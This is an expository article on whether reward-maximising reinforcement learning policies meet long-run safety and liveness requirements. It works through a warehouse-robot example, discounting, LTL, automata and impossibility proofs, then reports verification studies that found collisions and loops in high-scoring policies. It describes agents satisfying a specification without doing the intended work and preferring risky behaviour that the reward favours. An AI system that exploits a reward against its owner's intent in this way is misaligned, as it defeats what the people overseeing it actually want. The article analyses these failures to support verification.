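# Reward maximisation in deep reinforcement learning and formal guarantees on long-run behaviour

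## What does a reinforcement learning agent maximise, and what would a long-run guarantee say?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, training does this by adjusting a neural network. The approach has produced programs that play board games better than any human, and engineers now use it to train walking robots and warehouse vehicles.

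In formal verification, an older field, an engineer states a requirement in a precise language, builds a mathematical model of a system, and proves that the model meets the requirement. Many such requirements concern systems with no planned end. An operating system, for example, must never deadlock and must eventually serve every request. Verification becomes relevant to reinforcement learning when someone wants to use a learned controller where failure would have serious consequences. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes the lack of rigorous behavioural guarantees for neural network policies as a major barrier to deployment. Training aims for a high average reward, whereas a verification engineer wants a guarantee that covers every run, or nearly every run, however long it lasts.

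Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes from the shelves to a packing station and earns a reward of 1 for each delivery. Its owner also requires that it never enter the stairwell and that it keep returning to its charger for as long as it operates.

### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the robot's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A state of the warehouse might be a floor cell together with a battery level. The action "north" might move the robot one cell north with probability 0.98 and leave it in place, because its wheels slip, with probability 0.02. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and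 colleagues, 2025) adds a labelling function, which lists the facts that hold in each state. The robot example needs two labels, *stairs* and *charger*. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions in which every step has a probability above zero.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, it is usually a neural network that takes the state or sensor readings as input and outputs an action or a probability for each action. Once the policy is fixed, chance alone determines how a run unfolds, so any well-defined set of runs has a probability.

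A run without end can contain infinitely many rewards, so their plain sum may be infinite. The usual remedy is the discounted return,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ is a number below 1 and a reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t. As Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, this keeps the total bounded. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. At that setting a reward 100 steps ahead has a weight of 0.37, and a reward 500 steps ahead has a weight of less than 0.01. The value function gives the expected discounted return from each state under a given policy, where "expected" means the average over all the ways chance could fall out.

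An alternative is the limit-average reward, which is the average reward per step over the first N steps as N grows without bound. Rewards in any finite stretch of the run don't affect it. Suppose one policy receives a reward of 1 at each of the first 100 steps and nothing afterwards, while a second receives nothing for 100 steps and then 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, the first policy has the higher discounted return, about 63 against 37, but the second has the higher limit average, 1 against 0. Kazemi and colleagues argue that the average suits what they call continuing tasks, such as monitoring or process control, where the agent has a single lifetime without resets. They note that much of the field's success has come in episodic tasks, where the world resets after a finite stretch.

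### Training from short samples

Nobody can run a robot forever to measure its return, so training uses short samples. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, describes a typical current method, used to teach a humanoid robot a Japanese festival dance. 2,048 simulated copies of the robot run in parallel, each making 50 decisions a second. An episode, the stretch between two resets, lasts at most 500 steps, or 10 seconds. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), collects 24 steps from each copy, about half a second of movement, and then updates two networks. One is the policy. The other estimates the value function, which provides an estimate of the reward beyond the sample. PPO compares the result of each action with the value network's prediction, makes actions that did better than predicted more probable, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update.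 Training from scratch repeats this cycle 30,000 to 75,000 times. Such short episodes are common. In *LCLA* (2026), a study of wheeled-robot navigation, they stop at 15 seconds.

The estimate of rewards after an episode's cut-off has a large effect on what the agent learns. In the simplest version, the training target for the value of a state is r + γv(s′), where r is the reward just received and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. If an episode stopped only because time ran out, the target should still include γv(s′). Pardo and colleagues compared two kinds of agent on a simulated one-legged hopper. Agents that could see the remaining time and maximised reward only within it learned a "photo finish", diving forward at the end for extra distance and then falling. The other agents kept γv(s′) in the target at the cut-off. They trained on episodes of only 200 steps, and one learned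 to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the error that a cut-off introduces into the discounted return. If a simulation continues for m steps beyond the nominal limit, the missing tail contributes at most r_max·γᵐ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and 500 extra steps, the tail is less than 0.7, out of a maximum return of 100. A sample of modest length therefore contains nearly everything the discounted return depends on, but this is not true of the owner's two requirements.

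### Requirements on runs that never end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for requirements on infinite runs. Its formulas combine facts about the present state, such as *stairs*, with operators about time: X for "at the next step", F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until". The robot's first requirement is G not *stairs*. The second is GF *charger*, which means that at every moment a visit to the charger still lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely often. The order of the operators matters, since FG *charger* means that the robot eventually parks at the charger and never leaves. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, write some classic exercises as LTL formulas. Balancing a pole on a cart is G *up*, driving a car out of a valley is F *goal*, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it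 there is FG *up*.

Each run either satisfies a formula or violates it. A policy's satisfaction probability is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

The robot's first requirement, G not *stairs*, is a safety property, which says that something bad never happens. Its second, GF *charger*, is a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens or keeps happening. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction exact in *Defining Liveness*. A run violates a safety property at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. With a liveness property, any finite history can still be continued so that the property holds. For example, a robot that has not charged for a week could still go back to the charger, and keep going back. They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so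 an analysis that can handle both kinds can in principle handle any property.

A safety proof rests on an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. For the robot, this could be a set of cells that excludes the stairwell and that no move under the policy leads out of. A liveness proof must show that progress cannot stall for ever, typically by using a quantity that keeps falling until the good thing happens and that cannot fall indefinitely.

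"Return to the charger at least once in every 200 steps" is a safety property, because 200 steps without a visit violate it and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. It is easy to misclassify because it looks like a stricter form of GF *charger*, which is not a safety property.

Both requirements are hard because of their horizon. Yang and colleagues call a formula finite-horizon if, for some number H, the first H steps always decide whether the run satisfies it. "Stay out of the stairwell for the next 100 steps" is an example. A formula is infinite-horizon if no fixed number of steps is enough in every case. A finite record can refute G not *stairs* but never confirm it, and the reverse is true of F *goal*. A finite record can neither confirm nor refute GF *charger*, so even a log of the robot's first ten years would not settle whether the run satisfies that formula.

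### How an automaton tracks a requirement

LTL can express most of the requirements engineers want to write down, but not every requirement that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads the labels of a run one at a time. The requirements on infinite runs that such automata can check are called ω-regular properties, and they include everything LTL can express. A standard example of an ω-regular property that LTL cannot express is that a warning lamp must be lit at every even-numbered step and may be on or off at the odd-numbered ones.

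Two internal states, *fine* and *failed*, are enough to cover both of the robot's requirements. The automaton starts in *fine*. If the label *stairs* arrives, it moves to *failed* and stays there. While it is in *fine*, the label *charger* keeps it there through a specially marked step called an accepting transition, and any other label keeps it there through an ordinary step. A run satisfies both requirements exactly when the automaton takes accepting transitions infinitely often. This rule is called the Büchi condition, after the logician Julius Richard Büchi.

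Some properties, such as FG *charger*, can't be captured by an automaton of this kind if it is deterministic, meaning that its current state and input always fix its next state. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses automata that may make a single guess, here that the robot has now parked for good, and are deterministic from then on.

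The next step is to combine the automaton with the environment to form the product MDP. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is a state of the warehouse and q is a state of the automaton. When the robot takes action a in (s, q), the probability of arriving at (s′, q′) is the original probability of moving from s to s′ if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s, and 0 otherwise. A warehouse with 1,000 states yields a product with at most 2,000. The product can be far larger for longer formulas. Marzari and colleagues warn that it can be exponentially larger than the original system.

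The current state of the product contains all the history relevant to the requirement. Suppose the owner also wants the robot to visit the packing station infinitely often, and the charger and the station are at opposite ends of a corridor. A deterministic policy based only on the robot's position always sends it the same way from the middle, so the robot cannot keep visiting both ends. The correct direction depends on which end the robot visited last, which an automaton for the combined requirement records. A policy on the product can therefore choose actions from the current state alone, but following the same policy in the warehouse requires remembering the automaton's state.

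The product also turns a question about infinite time into one about reaching certain states. Hahn and colleagues use end components, which are parts of an MDP where the agent can stay forever while still being able to get from any state to any other. In each end component, some strategy will, with probability 1, stay inside and keep taking every available action in every state, so it takes any accepting transition there infinitely often. For Büchi automata of the kind used here, the best achievable satisfaction probability is therefore the highest probability of reaching an end component with an accepting transition. For the robot, such a component is a region of floor that includes the charger and where it can circulate without any risk of slipping into the stairwell.

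How often the accepting transitions occur is irrelevant. According to Hahn and colleagues, a policy that is certain to produce one every ten steps is better than a policy that has a 50% chance of producing none at all and otherwise produces one at every step.

### From certainty to a test score

Saying that a policy "satisfies" a requirement can mean quite different things. The kinds of assurance below are ordered roughly from strongest to weakest, with GF *charger* as the example.

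| Assurance | Meaning for the robot |
|---|---|
| Sure | Every possible run returns to the charger infinitely often |
| Almost sure | The runs that do so have a total probability of 1 |
| Threshold | The runs that do so have a total probability of at least some stated number, such as 0.99 |
| PAC guarantee | After a number of training samples fixed in advance, the learned policy is, with high probability, close to the best achievable |
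| Test score | The robot reached its charger in a certain share of a finite number of trials |

The first two differ only in how they treat runs that are possible but have probability zero. Suppose the robot's plug latches with probability 0.9 at each attempt and the robot keeps trying. The model allows an endless string of failures, but with probability zero, so the robot recharges almost surely but not surely. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, note that sure objectives do not depend on the exact transition probabilities, because chance can be replaced with an adversary who picks the worst outcome each time. A sure guarantee therefore holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as its list of possible outcomes is right.

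In a finite model, a safety property that holds with probability 1 also holds with certainty. A run that enters the stairwell does so after finitely many steps, each with a positive probability, so any possible violation has a positive probability too. A sensible owner might therefore ask for certainty about the stairs and only probability 1 for the charger. *Threshold Constraints with Guarantees for Parity Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) covers this combination and gives an example in which a single strategy satisfies one property surely and another almost surely.

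A threshold guarantee is weaker than it sounds over a short horizon and harder to meet than it sounds over an infinite one. If the robot has a constant one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the stairwell at each step, it has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps and no chance of surviving for ever. Meeting any positive threshold for G not *stairs* over an infinite run therefore requires the risk per step to fall towards zero.

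A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee applies to a learning algorithm. In Yang and colleagues' definition, the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best achievable. The number of samples it may use depends on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Because the policy is compared with the best achievable, if no policy can keep out of the stairwell with probability above 0.7, a policy that does so with probability 0.69 may count as a success. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, point to efficient PAC algorithms for discounted rewards, but a guarantee about discounted reward does not directly cover avoiding the stairwell or reaching a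 charger. They distinguish PAC guarantees from the weaker notion of convergence in the limit, under which the learned policies approach the best value as training continues indefinitely, but nothing is guaranteed about the policy at any particular time.

Most deployed systems come with a test score. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*, tested learned navigation on real warehouse robots and in simulation. Each simulated evaluation used 640 trials per environment, each ending when the robot reached its goal, collided or ran out of time. In the real facility, better training data raised the success rate of the learned controllers from 65.3% to 91.7%. These scores are useful for comparing controllers, but they are weak evidence about an endless run, and even a perfect score would not be much stronger. A robot that succeeded in all 640 independent trials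 could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate of nearly 0.5% per trip, and at that rate 1,000 trips would almost certainly include a failure.

Each formal guarantee holds only relative to a model and a specification. The model may be wrong. For example, a wet floor can make the wheels slip sideways when the MDP contains only slips on the spot, or a camera can fail to recognise the stairwell, so that the label never appears. Marzari and colleagues point out that some proofs cover only a single decision, for instance that the network never selects "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead, and that small errors can still add up to a collision over many steps. A proof about runs must cover the policy and its environment together, which requires knowing the environment's dynamics or having a conservative approximation of them.

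An agent may also satisfy the specification in ways that its author did not intend. GF *charger* allows the gaps between visits to grow without limit, so they can exceed the life of any battery. A robot that drives to its charger on the first day and stays there forever satisfies both of the owner's requirements without delivering anything.

That idle robot satisfies the requirement perfectly, yet its return of zero is the worst possible score. More worryingly, a policy can score well and fail the requirement, because discounting can favour one that ends in the stairwell. The score in simulation also does not reliably rank policies by how well they perform in the world. In Shehata's project, a policy with a final reward of 35.4 performed better on the physical robot than its predecessor with 40.3, because its training had included realistic errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.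 Training produces a policy with a high expected sum of rewards, but the owner wants to know which runs can happen and with what probability, so we need to ask what, if anything, links the two.

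## Why can the policy with the highest expected reward break a long-run requirement?

Training a robot for longer or using a larger network does not always stop it from breaking a rule. Even if the algorithm found the policy with the highest expected discounted return exactly, that policy could still enter the stairwell with probability 1.

### Fast and slow driving

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the warehouse robot earns a reward at every step instead of at every delivery. Driving fast earns 1 per step, but at each step the robot skids into the stairwell with probability p = 0.001, which ends the run. Driving slowly earns 0.9 per step and is always safe. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

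The slow robot's return is 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90. The fast robot earns 1 now, and with probability 0.999 it is still driving at the next step, where its expected return is the same as before, discounted by 0.99. Its expected return V therefore satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.999 × V, which gives V ≈ 91.0. The robot faces the same choice at every step, so switching between speeds does no better, and the optimal policy is always to drive fast. A robot that follows this policy crashes within 1,000 steps with probability about 63%, and eventually with probability 1.

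A crash removes only the rewards that would have come after it, and discounting has already reduced those. The fraction of the return lost to crashing, on average, is the sum over all steps of the probability that the crash happens at that step times the step's discount weight. This sum is p/(1 − γ(1 − p)), or about 0.091. A crash that is certain to happen eventually therefore lowers the expected return by as much as a chance of about 9.1% of crashing at the very first step. About 80% of fast robots drive for at least 230 steps, by which point each has collected a discounted reward of more than 90, which is more than the slow robot collects in an endless run.

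### Crash penalties and larger discount factors

The obvious repair is to subtract a penalty c when the robot crashes. Since the crash has a weight of 0.091, the penalty lowers the fast robot's return by 0.091c, and the two policies draw level at c = 10.9. In general, with γ = 0.99, slow driving is the better policy only if

c > 0.1/p − 89.1.

Another fix is to omit the penalty and raise γ, so that distant rewards count for more. Slow driving is then better only if γ > 1/(1 + 9p). Both thresholds depend on p.

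| Risk per step, p | Steps until half of the fast robots have crashed | Penalty needed at γ = 0.99 | γ needed without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 | 10.9 | 0.9911 |
| 0.0001 | about 6,900 | about 911 | 0.9991 |
| 0.00001 | about 69,000 | about 9,911 | 0.99991 |
| 0.000001 | about 690,000 | about 99,911 | 0.999991 |

A designer who knows p can calculate a penalty that works, but in reinforcement learning p is usually unknown. Whatever c and γ the designer picks, fast driving becomes optimal again once p is below 0.1/(c + 0.9γ/(1 − γ)). For a penalty of 1,000 and γ = 0.999, this threshold is about 0.00005. Fast driving still breaks the owner's rule at these lower risks, because over an endless run the robot crashes with probability 1.

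This seems to conflict with a theorem in *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), which says that the optimal policy is always safe if the penalty for failure is above some finite threshold. The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, where an action in a given state always has the same outcome, and a limit T on the number of steps between the moment failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself. Under these assumptions, a fatal mistake always leads to failure within T steps, so the failure has a discount weight of at least γ^T, and a large enough penalty outweighs anything the agent could earn in the meantime.

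The penalty can still be large. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is too close to a pedestrian and too fast to stop, although it has not hit anyone yet. In their version the agent stays in the failure state and loses C at every step from then on. If failure follows within H steps of the fatal mistake, it is enough that

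C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest task rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 when H is 10, and 151 when H is 500. The task rewards matter as well. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to hold its orbit, with γ = 0.6. When the reward came only at the exact equilibrium, any penalty above zero was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right altitude, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111, although the largest reward was 1.

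When transitions are random, a failure can have arbitrarily little weight in the expected reward. If a fast robot crashes at the next step only with probability p, the penalty has to grow roughly like 1/p. The penalty in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the same dependence. It is r_max/(pγⁿ(1 − γ)), where p may be as small as bⁿ and b is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the model. Setting this penalty requires knowing b, or at least a lower bound on it, before training starts.

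*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies undiscounted tasks that end either at a goal or in a failure. It gives a sufficient penalty for failure that is proportional to D/C, where D is the longest expected duration of a run under any policy and C measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. As the environment becomes more random, C can shrink towards zero, which makes the penalty grow without limit. Calculating C requires the outcome probabilities of every policy, so the paper's practical algorithm estimates the penalty from the agent's own value function and treats C as 1, which is exact only without randomness. Choosing an enormous penalty instead can slow learning, as larger penalties did in the paper's grid-world experiment.

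The problem remains even when the requirement tolerates a little risk. Massiani and colleagues construct a small example in which the agent should fail occasionally but not too often. Constant failure is optimal if the penalty for failing is below 10, and complete caution is optimal if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every policy is optimal, so the reward does not favour the permitted level of risk.

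Raising γ has better theoretical support. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that every finite MDP has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the limit-average reward. The slow robot has a limit average of 0.9 and the fast robot, which earns nothing after its crash, has 0. So in this example any γ above 0.9911, the threshold in the table, is certain to produce the safe policy.

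The threshold is hard to find without already knowing the MDP. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the common denominator of all the probabilities and rewards. For the robot, with two states (driving and crashed) and a denominator of 1,000, their formula shows only that the threshold is below 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁵³. A designer also can't rely on raising γ a little at a time and stopping when the policy looks right, because the optimal policy can change back and forth as γ increases. In one of their examples, one action gives an immediate reward of 1, and another gives 6 after one step and −8 after two, for a value of 6γ − 8γ². The first action is better when γ is below 1/4, worse between 1/4 and 1/2, and better again above 1/2. They prove that such reversals can occur any number of times.

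### Why no discounted reward works for every environment

Changing the reward function does not solve this problem in general, even if the new function rewards other events or has a memory, so that the same step earns different amounts depending on what happened earlier. Alur and colleagues prove this for the requirement of reaching a goal, F *goal*. They show that no reward function and discount factor, chosen without knowledge of the transition probabilities, can ensure that every policy with the highest expected discounted reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the requirement.

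Suppose the robot has to reach its charger. It can take a quick route past the stairwell, where it may fall, or wait for a freight lift that arrives with probability 0.01 at each step. The lift eventually arrives with probability 1, so waiting is certain to succeed in the long run. If the robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise, then with γ = 0.99 waiting is worth about 0.497. A quick route that succeeds half the time is worth 0.5, so it is optimal under this reward. Some other reward function might rank these two routes correctly, but for every reward function there are probabilities for which it ranks them wrongly.

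The proof starts by assuming that some reward function works for all probabilities. In the first case, the warehouse's quick route always succeeds and the lift never comes. Only the quick route reaches the charger, so its run must earn more than waiting forever, by some margin ε. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t add up to at most ε/2.

Next, let the lift arrive at each step with a probability so small that it almost certainly does not come in the first t steps. A robot that waits now reaches the charger with probability 1. But during those t steps its run is almost always identical to that of a robot whose lift never comes, and later steps can add very little reward, so waiting still earns less than the quick route. Finally, let the quick route fail with a probability small enough that it still has the higher expected reward. It now succeeds with probability below 1,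 while waiting succeeds with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption.

Memory makes no difference because two runs that have been identical for t steps leave identical memories. Alur and colleagues point out that their proof covers any bounded reward, even one that depends on the whole history. However, the theorem assumes that the designer fixes the reward and γ before the unfavourable probabilities are chosen, so it does not rule out a reward that works in a particular warehouse whose probabilities are known. It also applies only to discounted rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) avoids it by using limit averages and rewards with finite memory.

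According to Alur and colleagues, the argument is easy to adapt to safety. In a variant of the warehouse example, the reward is designed only for safety, so the robot earns nothing for driving and receives −1 for entering the stairwell. It starts on a slippery upper floor, where it has a 0.001 chance of falling in at every step it stays there. It can instead go down a wet ramp once, with a 10% chance of falling in. If it reaches the bottom, it is safe forever. With γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward is −0.091 for staying on the upper floor and −0.1 for taking the ramp. The optimal policy therefore stays upstairs and eventually falls with probability 1, although the ramp offers a 90% chance of never falling.

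*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses the same reward, 0 for safe runs and −1 for a failure, in environments that the agent can only partly observe. It proves that maximising this reward becomes equivalent to maximising the probability of staying safe as the discount factor γ tends to 1. In the ramp example, any γ above about 0.991 is close enough. If the upper floor were less slippery, γ would have to be closer to 1. The approximation can be made arbitrarily good, but choosing a suitable γ in advance requires knowing something about p.

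### How small risks add up

If a robot has the same risk of falling at every step, however small, the risk accumulates and its probability of never falling is zero. A fast robot with a one-in-100,000 risk per step, taking one step per second, has a 58% chance of falling on its first day.

A robot that grows more careful over time may avoid eventual failure, but only if its risk falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk of failure at step t is 1/t, counting from the second step. The risk tends to zero, but so does the probability of surviving to step N, which is 1/N. If the risk is 1/t² instead, the probability of surviving forever is one half. For the robot to have any chance of surviving forever, the risks at all the steps must have a finite sum, and no single risk may be 1. A policy that looks only at the current state of a finite MDP cannot reduce its risk gradually, since the same state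 always carries the same risk. If it keeps returning to risky states, it will fail with probability 1.

As a result, the probability of satisfying a safety requirement can change abruptly. When p rises from zero to one in a million, the fast robot's probability of staying out of the stairwell forever falls from 1 to 0, while its discounted return falls only from 100 to 99.99. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) describes the same sensitivity for LTL requirements in general, where a slight change in the probabilities can make an unreachable state reachable.

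Alur and colleagues use this mismatch to prove a second impossibility result, in which the designer may change the environment as well as the reward, for example by adding states or random endings. The translation must ensure that any policy close enough to optimal for the new reward is also close to optimal for the original requirement. No such translation from safety requirements to discounted rewards exists, at least if each step of the new environment uses at most one step of the old one. This is because discounted values change smoothly with the environment's transition probabilities, whereas the probability of meeting a safety requirement can jump.

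Discounting is only part of the explanation, because an expectation already lets a large gain in most runs outweigh a disaster in a few. Suppose the robot works a shift of 100 steps and its owner adds up the rewards without discounting. The slow robot earns 90. At p = 0.001 the fast robot earns 95.2 on average, even though 9.5% of fast robots crash during the shift. Slow driving earns more only if a shift lasts longer than about 215 steps. The rarer the failure, the less it affects the average. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.00001, the fast robot's return is 99.9, only 0.1% below what it would be if the stairwell did not exist. Under an expected reward, enough extra deliveries can always make up for a fall, whereas a rule such as "never enter the stairwell" does not allow that trade-off.

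### When discounting is the right objective

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar argue in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that a distant failure should count for less. For a system with no planned end, they consider a possible bug in the far future "less troubling than a potential bug today", and they develop discounted versions of the usual system properties on that basis. If the owner expects to replace the robot's software next year, they have little reason to accept a much slower robot today to avoid a fault that is likely to appear only after a century.

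Discounting can also be interpreted exactly as a limited lifetime. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, regardless of its state. Its expected undiscounted total reward equals the expected discounted return of the same process without stopping. With γ = 0.99, the process describes a warehouse robot that its owner will retire after 100 steps on average, and the weight of 0.091 is the probability that a fast robot falls down the stairs before it retires. Fast driving gives the owner the highest expected total reward, but it breaks a rule that no robot may enter the stairwell, because about one in eleven fast robots does.

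The interpretation requires that the chance of stopping not depend on what the agent does, so γ cannot represent the crash itself. A designer who left the stairwell out of the model and relied on the discount to account for accidents would be assigning the same accident rate to both speeds, and the robot would have no reason to slow down. The interpretation also requires γ to match the real lifetime or the real preference for early results. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, consider discounting problematic in environments with no inherent notion of discounting.

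Realistic lifetimes put γ very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a plant that makes one decision an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.999998. At that value, slow driving would be optimal for any p above roughly 0.0000002. Training often uses a much lower γ. Thomas and colleagues set it to 0.99 in all their experiments with simulated walking robots. At 50 decisions a second, the rate of Shehata's dancing humanoid, that would correspond to an expected lifetime of two seconds. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications γ is only a parameter that makes the learning algorithm converge or keeps its estimates from varying too much, and is unrelated to the system's expected lifetime.

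## Do trained policies with high scores fail this way in practice?

The fast robot falls into the stairwell because its policy is optimal for the reward it receives. A trained neural network is at best close to optimal, so it can also fail by making mistakes that reduce its reward, in states so rare that its average score barely changes. Researchers have found both kinds of failure in trained policies with excellent scores.

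### What a neural network adds to the problem

In a small MDP, an agent can keep a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges to the optimal values. Tables quickly become impossible as the number of states grows. For example, the Atari 2600 games console has only 128 bytes of memory, but they can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different patterns.

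Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and adjusts its weights to reduce the average of

(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

over a store of past experience. The convergence proof for tables no longer applies. Correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, because they share the same weights. The target depends on the network's own estimates, and each update changes the agent's behaviour and therefore the data it learns from next.

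Because training reduces an average error, a state that appears once in a million steps has almost no influence on the weights, and the network extrapolates its output there from more common states. Short episodes can leave some states out of training entirely. If every training episode of the warehouse robot starts with a full battery and ends after ten seconds, the robot never has a low battery, and its score doesn't measure whether it would head for the charger if it did. On a longer run, as Marzari and colleagues stress, the policy's own actions determine which states it meets, so early errors can take it further from what it saw in training.

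Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, measured this kind of extrapolation on three tasks. For each task they selected 16 agents that had the same network design and scored well under training conditions. When they moved a pole-balancing cart to a longer track, far from where its training episodes had started, 11 of the 16 agents scored poorly. In a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 4 of 16 failed after the researchers changed the starting point and moved the goal further up the hill. The third task used Aurora, a program that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. These agents had started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity in training, and 9 of 16 failed when they started at up to 8 times capacity. Because all 48 agents had scored well in training, those scores were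 of little use for predicting which would fail.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of Atari agents dropped sharply even when the games they had trained on were simplified. The researchers attribute the drop to the agents' reliance on shortcuts.

### Collisions and endless loops in 780 navigation policies

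Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, examined policies for the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that is common in research. The robot has no map. Its network receives seven distance readings, spaced 30° apart, and the direction and distance of the target. It has two hidden layers of only 16 neurons each, and it chooses between moving 5 cm forward, turning 30° left and turning 30° right. At each step the reward is

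3 × (reduction in distance to the target) − 0.001,

with an extra +1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision.

The researchers used three training algorithms. DDQN is a form of deep Q-learning, Reinforce adjusts the policy directly, and PPO is the algorithm that trained Shehata's dancing humanoid. For each algorithm they kept 260 policies, five from different stages of training for each of 52 random seeds. All 780 had a success rate of at least 96% in training.

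They then used a solver that either finds an input that triggers a given fault or proves that no such input exists. Three of the six faults were collisions, in which the robot detects an obstacle less than 18.5 cm away (straight ahead, or slightly to the left or right), has room to turn, and drives forward anyway. The other three were endless loops, in which the robot alternates between right and left turns, spins left, or spins right. The policies are deterministic, so a robot that returns to exactly the same readings without having moved will repeat the same turns forever. Two steps are therefore enough to prove an alternating loop, and twelve turns of 30° are enough to prove an endless spin.

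The solver found at least one collision fault in 752 of the 780 policies, and at least one fault of any kind in 778.

| Fault | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies with at least one collision fault, out of 260 | 260 | 256 | 236 |
| Policies with an alternating loop, out of 260 | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Share of completed spin checks that found an endless spin | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |
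| Cases where further training brought a spin back | 21 | 10 | 1 |

PPO did best overall and produced the only two policies without a detected fault, but it was more prone to alternating loops than Reinforce. One of those two policies would drive towards an obstacle slightly over 0.42 metres away, while the other would not move forward if the obstacle was closer than 0.88 metres. The last row of the table shows the number of cases where a policy learned not to spin and then lost this ability with more training, so choosing the longest-trained policy is not a safe rule.

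The researchers counted a collision only if the network preferred "forward" by a larger margin than in three-quarters of its ordinary decisions, which ruled out near-ties between two actions. They also compared the solver with a gradient attack, which starts from one input and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that makes the network favour the wrong action more. The attack found 1,421 of the collision faults, while the solver found 2,126, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a policy is safe.

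In trials on a physical Turtlebot, policies flagged by the solver did collide or get stuck, but Amir, Corsi and colleagues report no failure rate. The solver could choose any combination of readings within the stated limits, including some that a real room might rarely or never produce. Policies trained with Reinforce and PPO normally pick actions at random according to learned probabilities, but the researchers made them deterministic for the search. If the choices were random and "forward" kept some fixed positive probability, a robot would almost surely leave an alternating loop eventually.

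### Safety rules in Atari games

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games and checked whether six of the best available agents, trained with algorithms published between 2015 and 2018, satisfied them. Some properties are hard to satisfy, such as never losing a life, but others require almost no foresight. In *Assault*, the player must not fire so often that the gun overheats, and in *Double Dunk*, a basketball game, the player must not step off the court.

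The games are deterministic, so the researchers varied the starts by making each agent wait one of 30 different numbers of frames before playing. They ran all 30 cases and checked every state, which settles whether an agent is safe for those starts. All six agents violated 24 of the 42 properties, and all six satisfied only 4, which agents acting at random also satisfy more than half the time. Some agents never died in certain games but violated properties that take no planning to satisfy.

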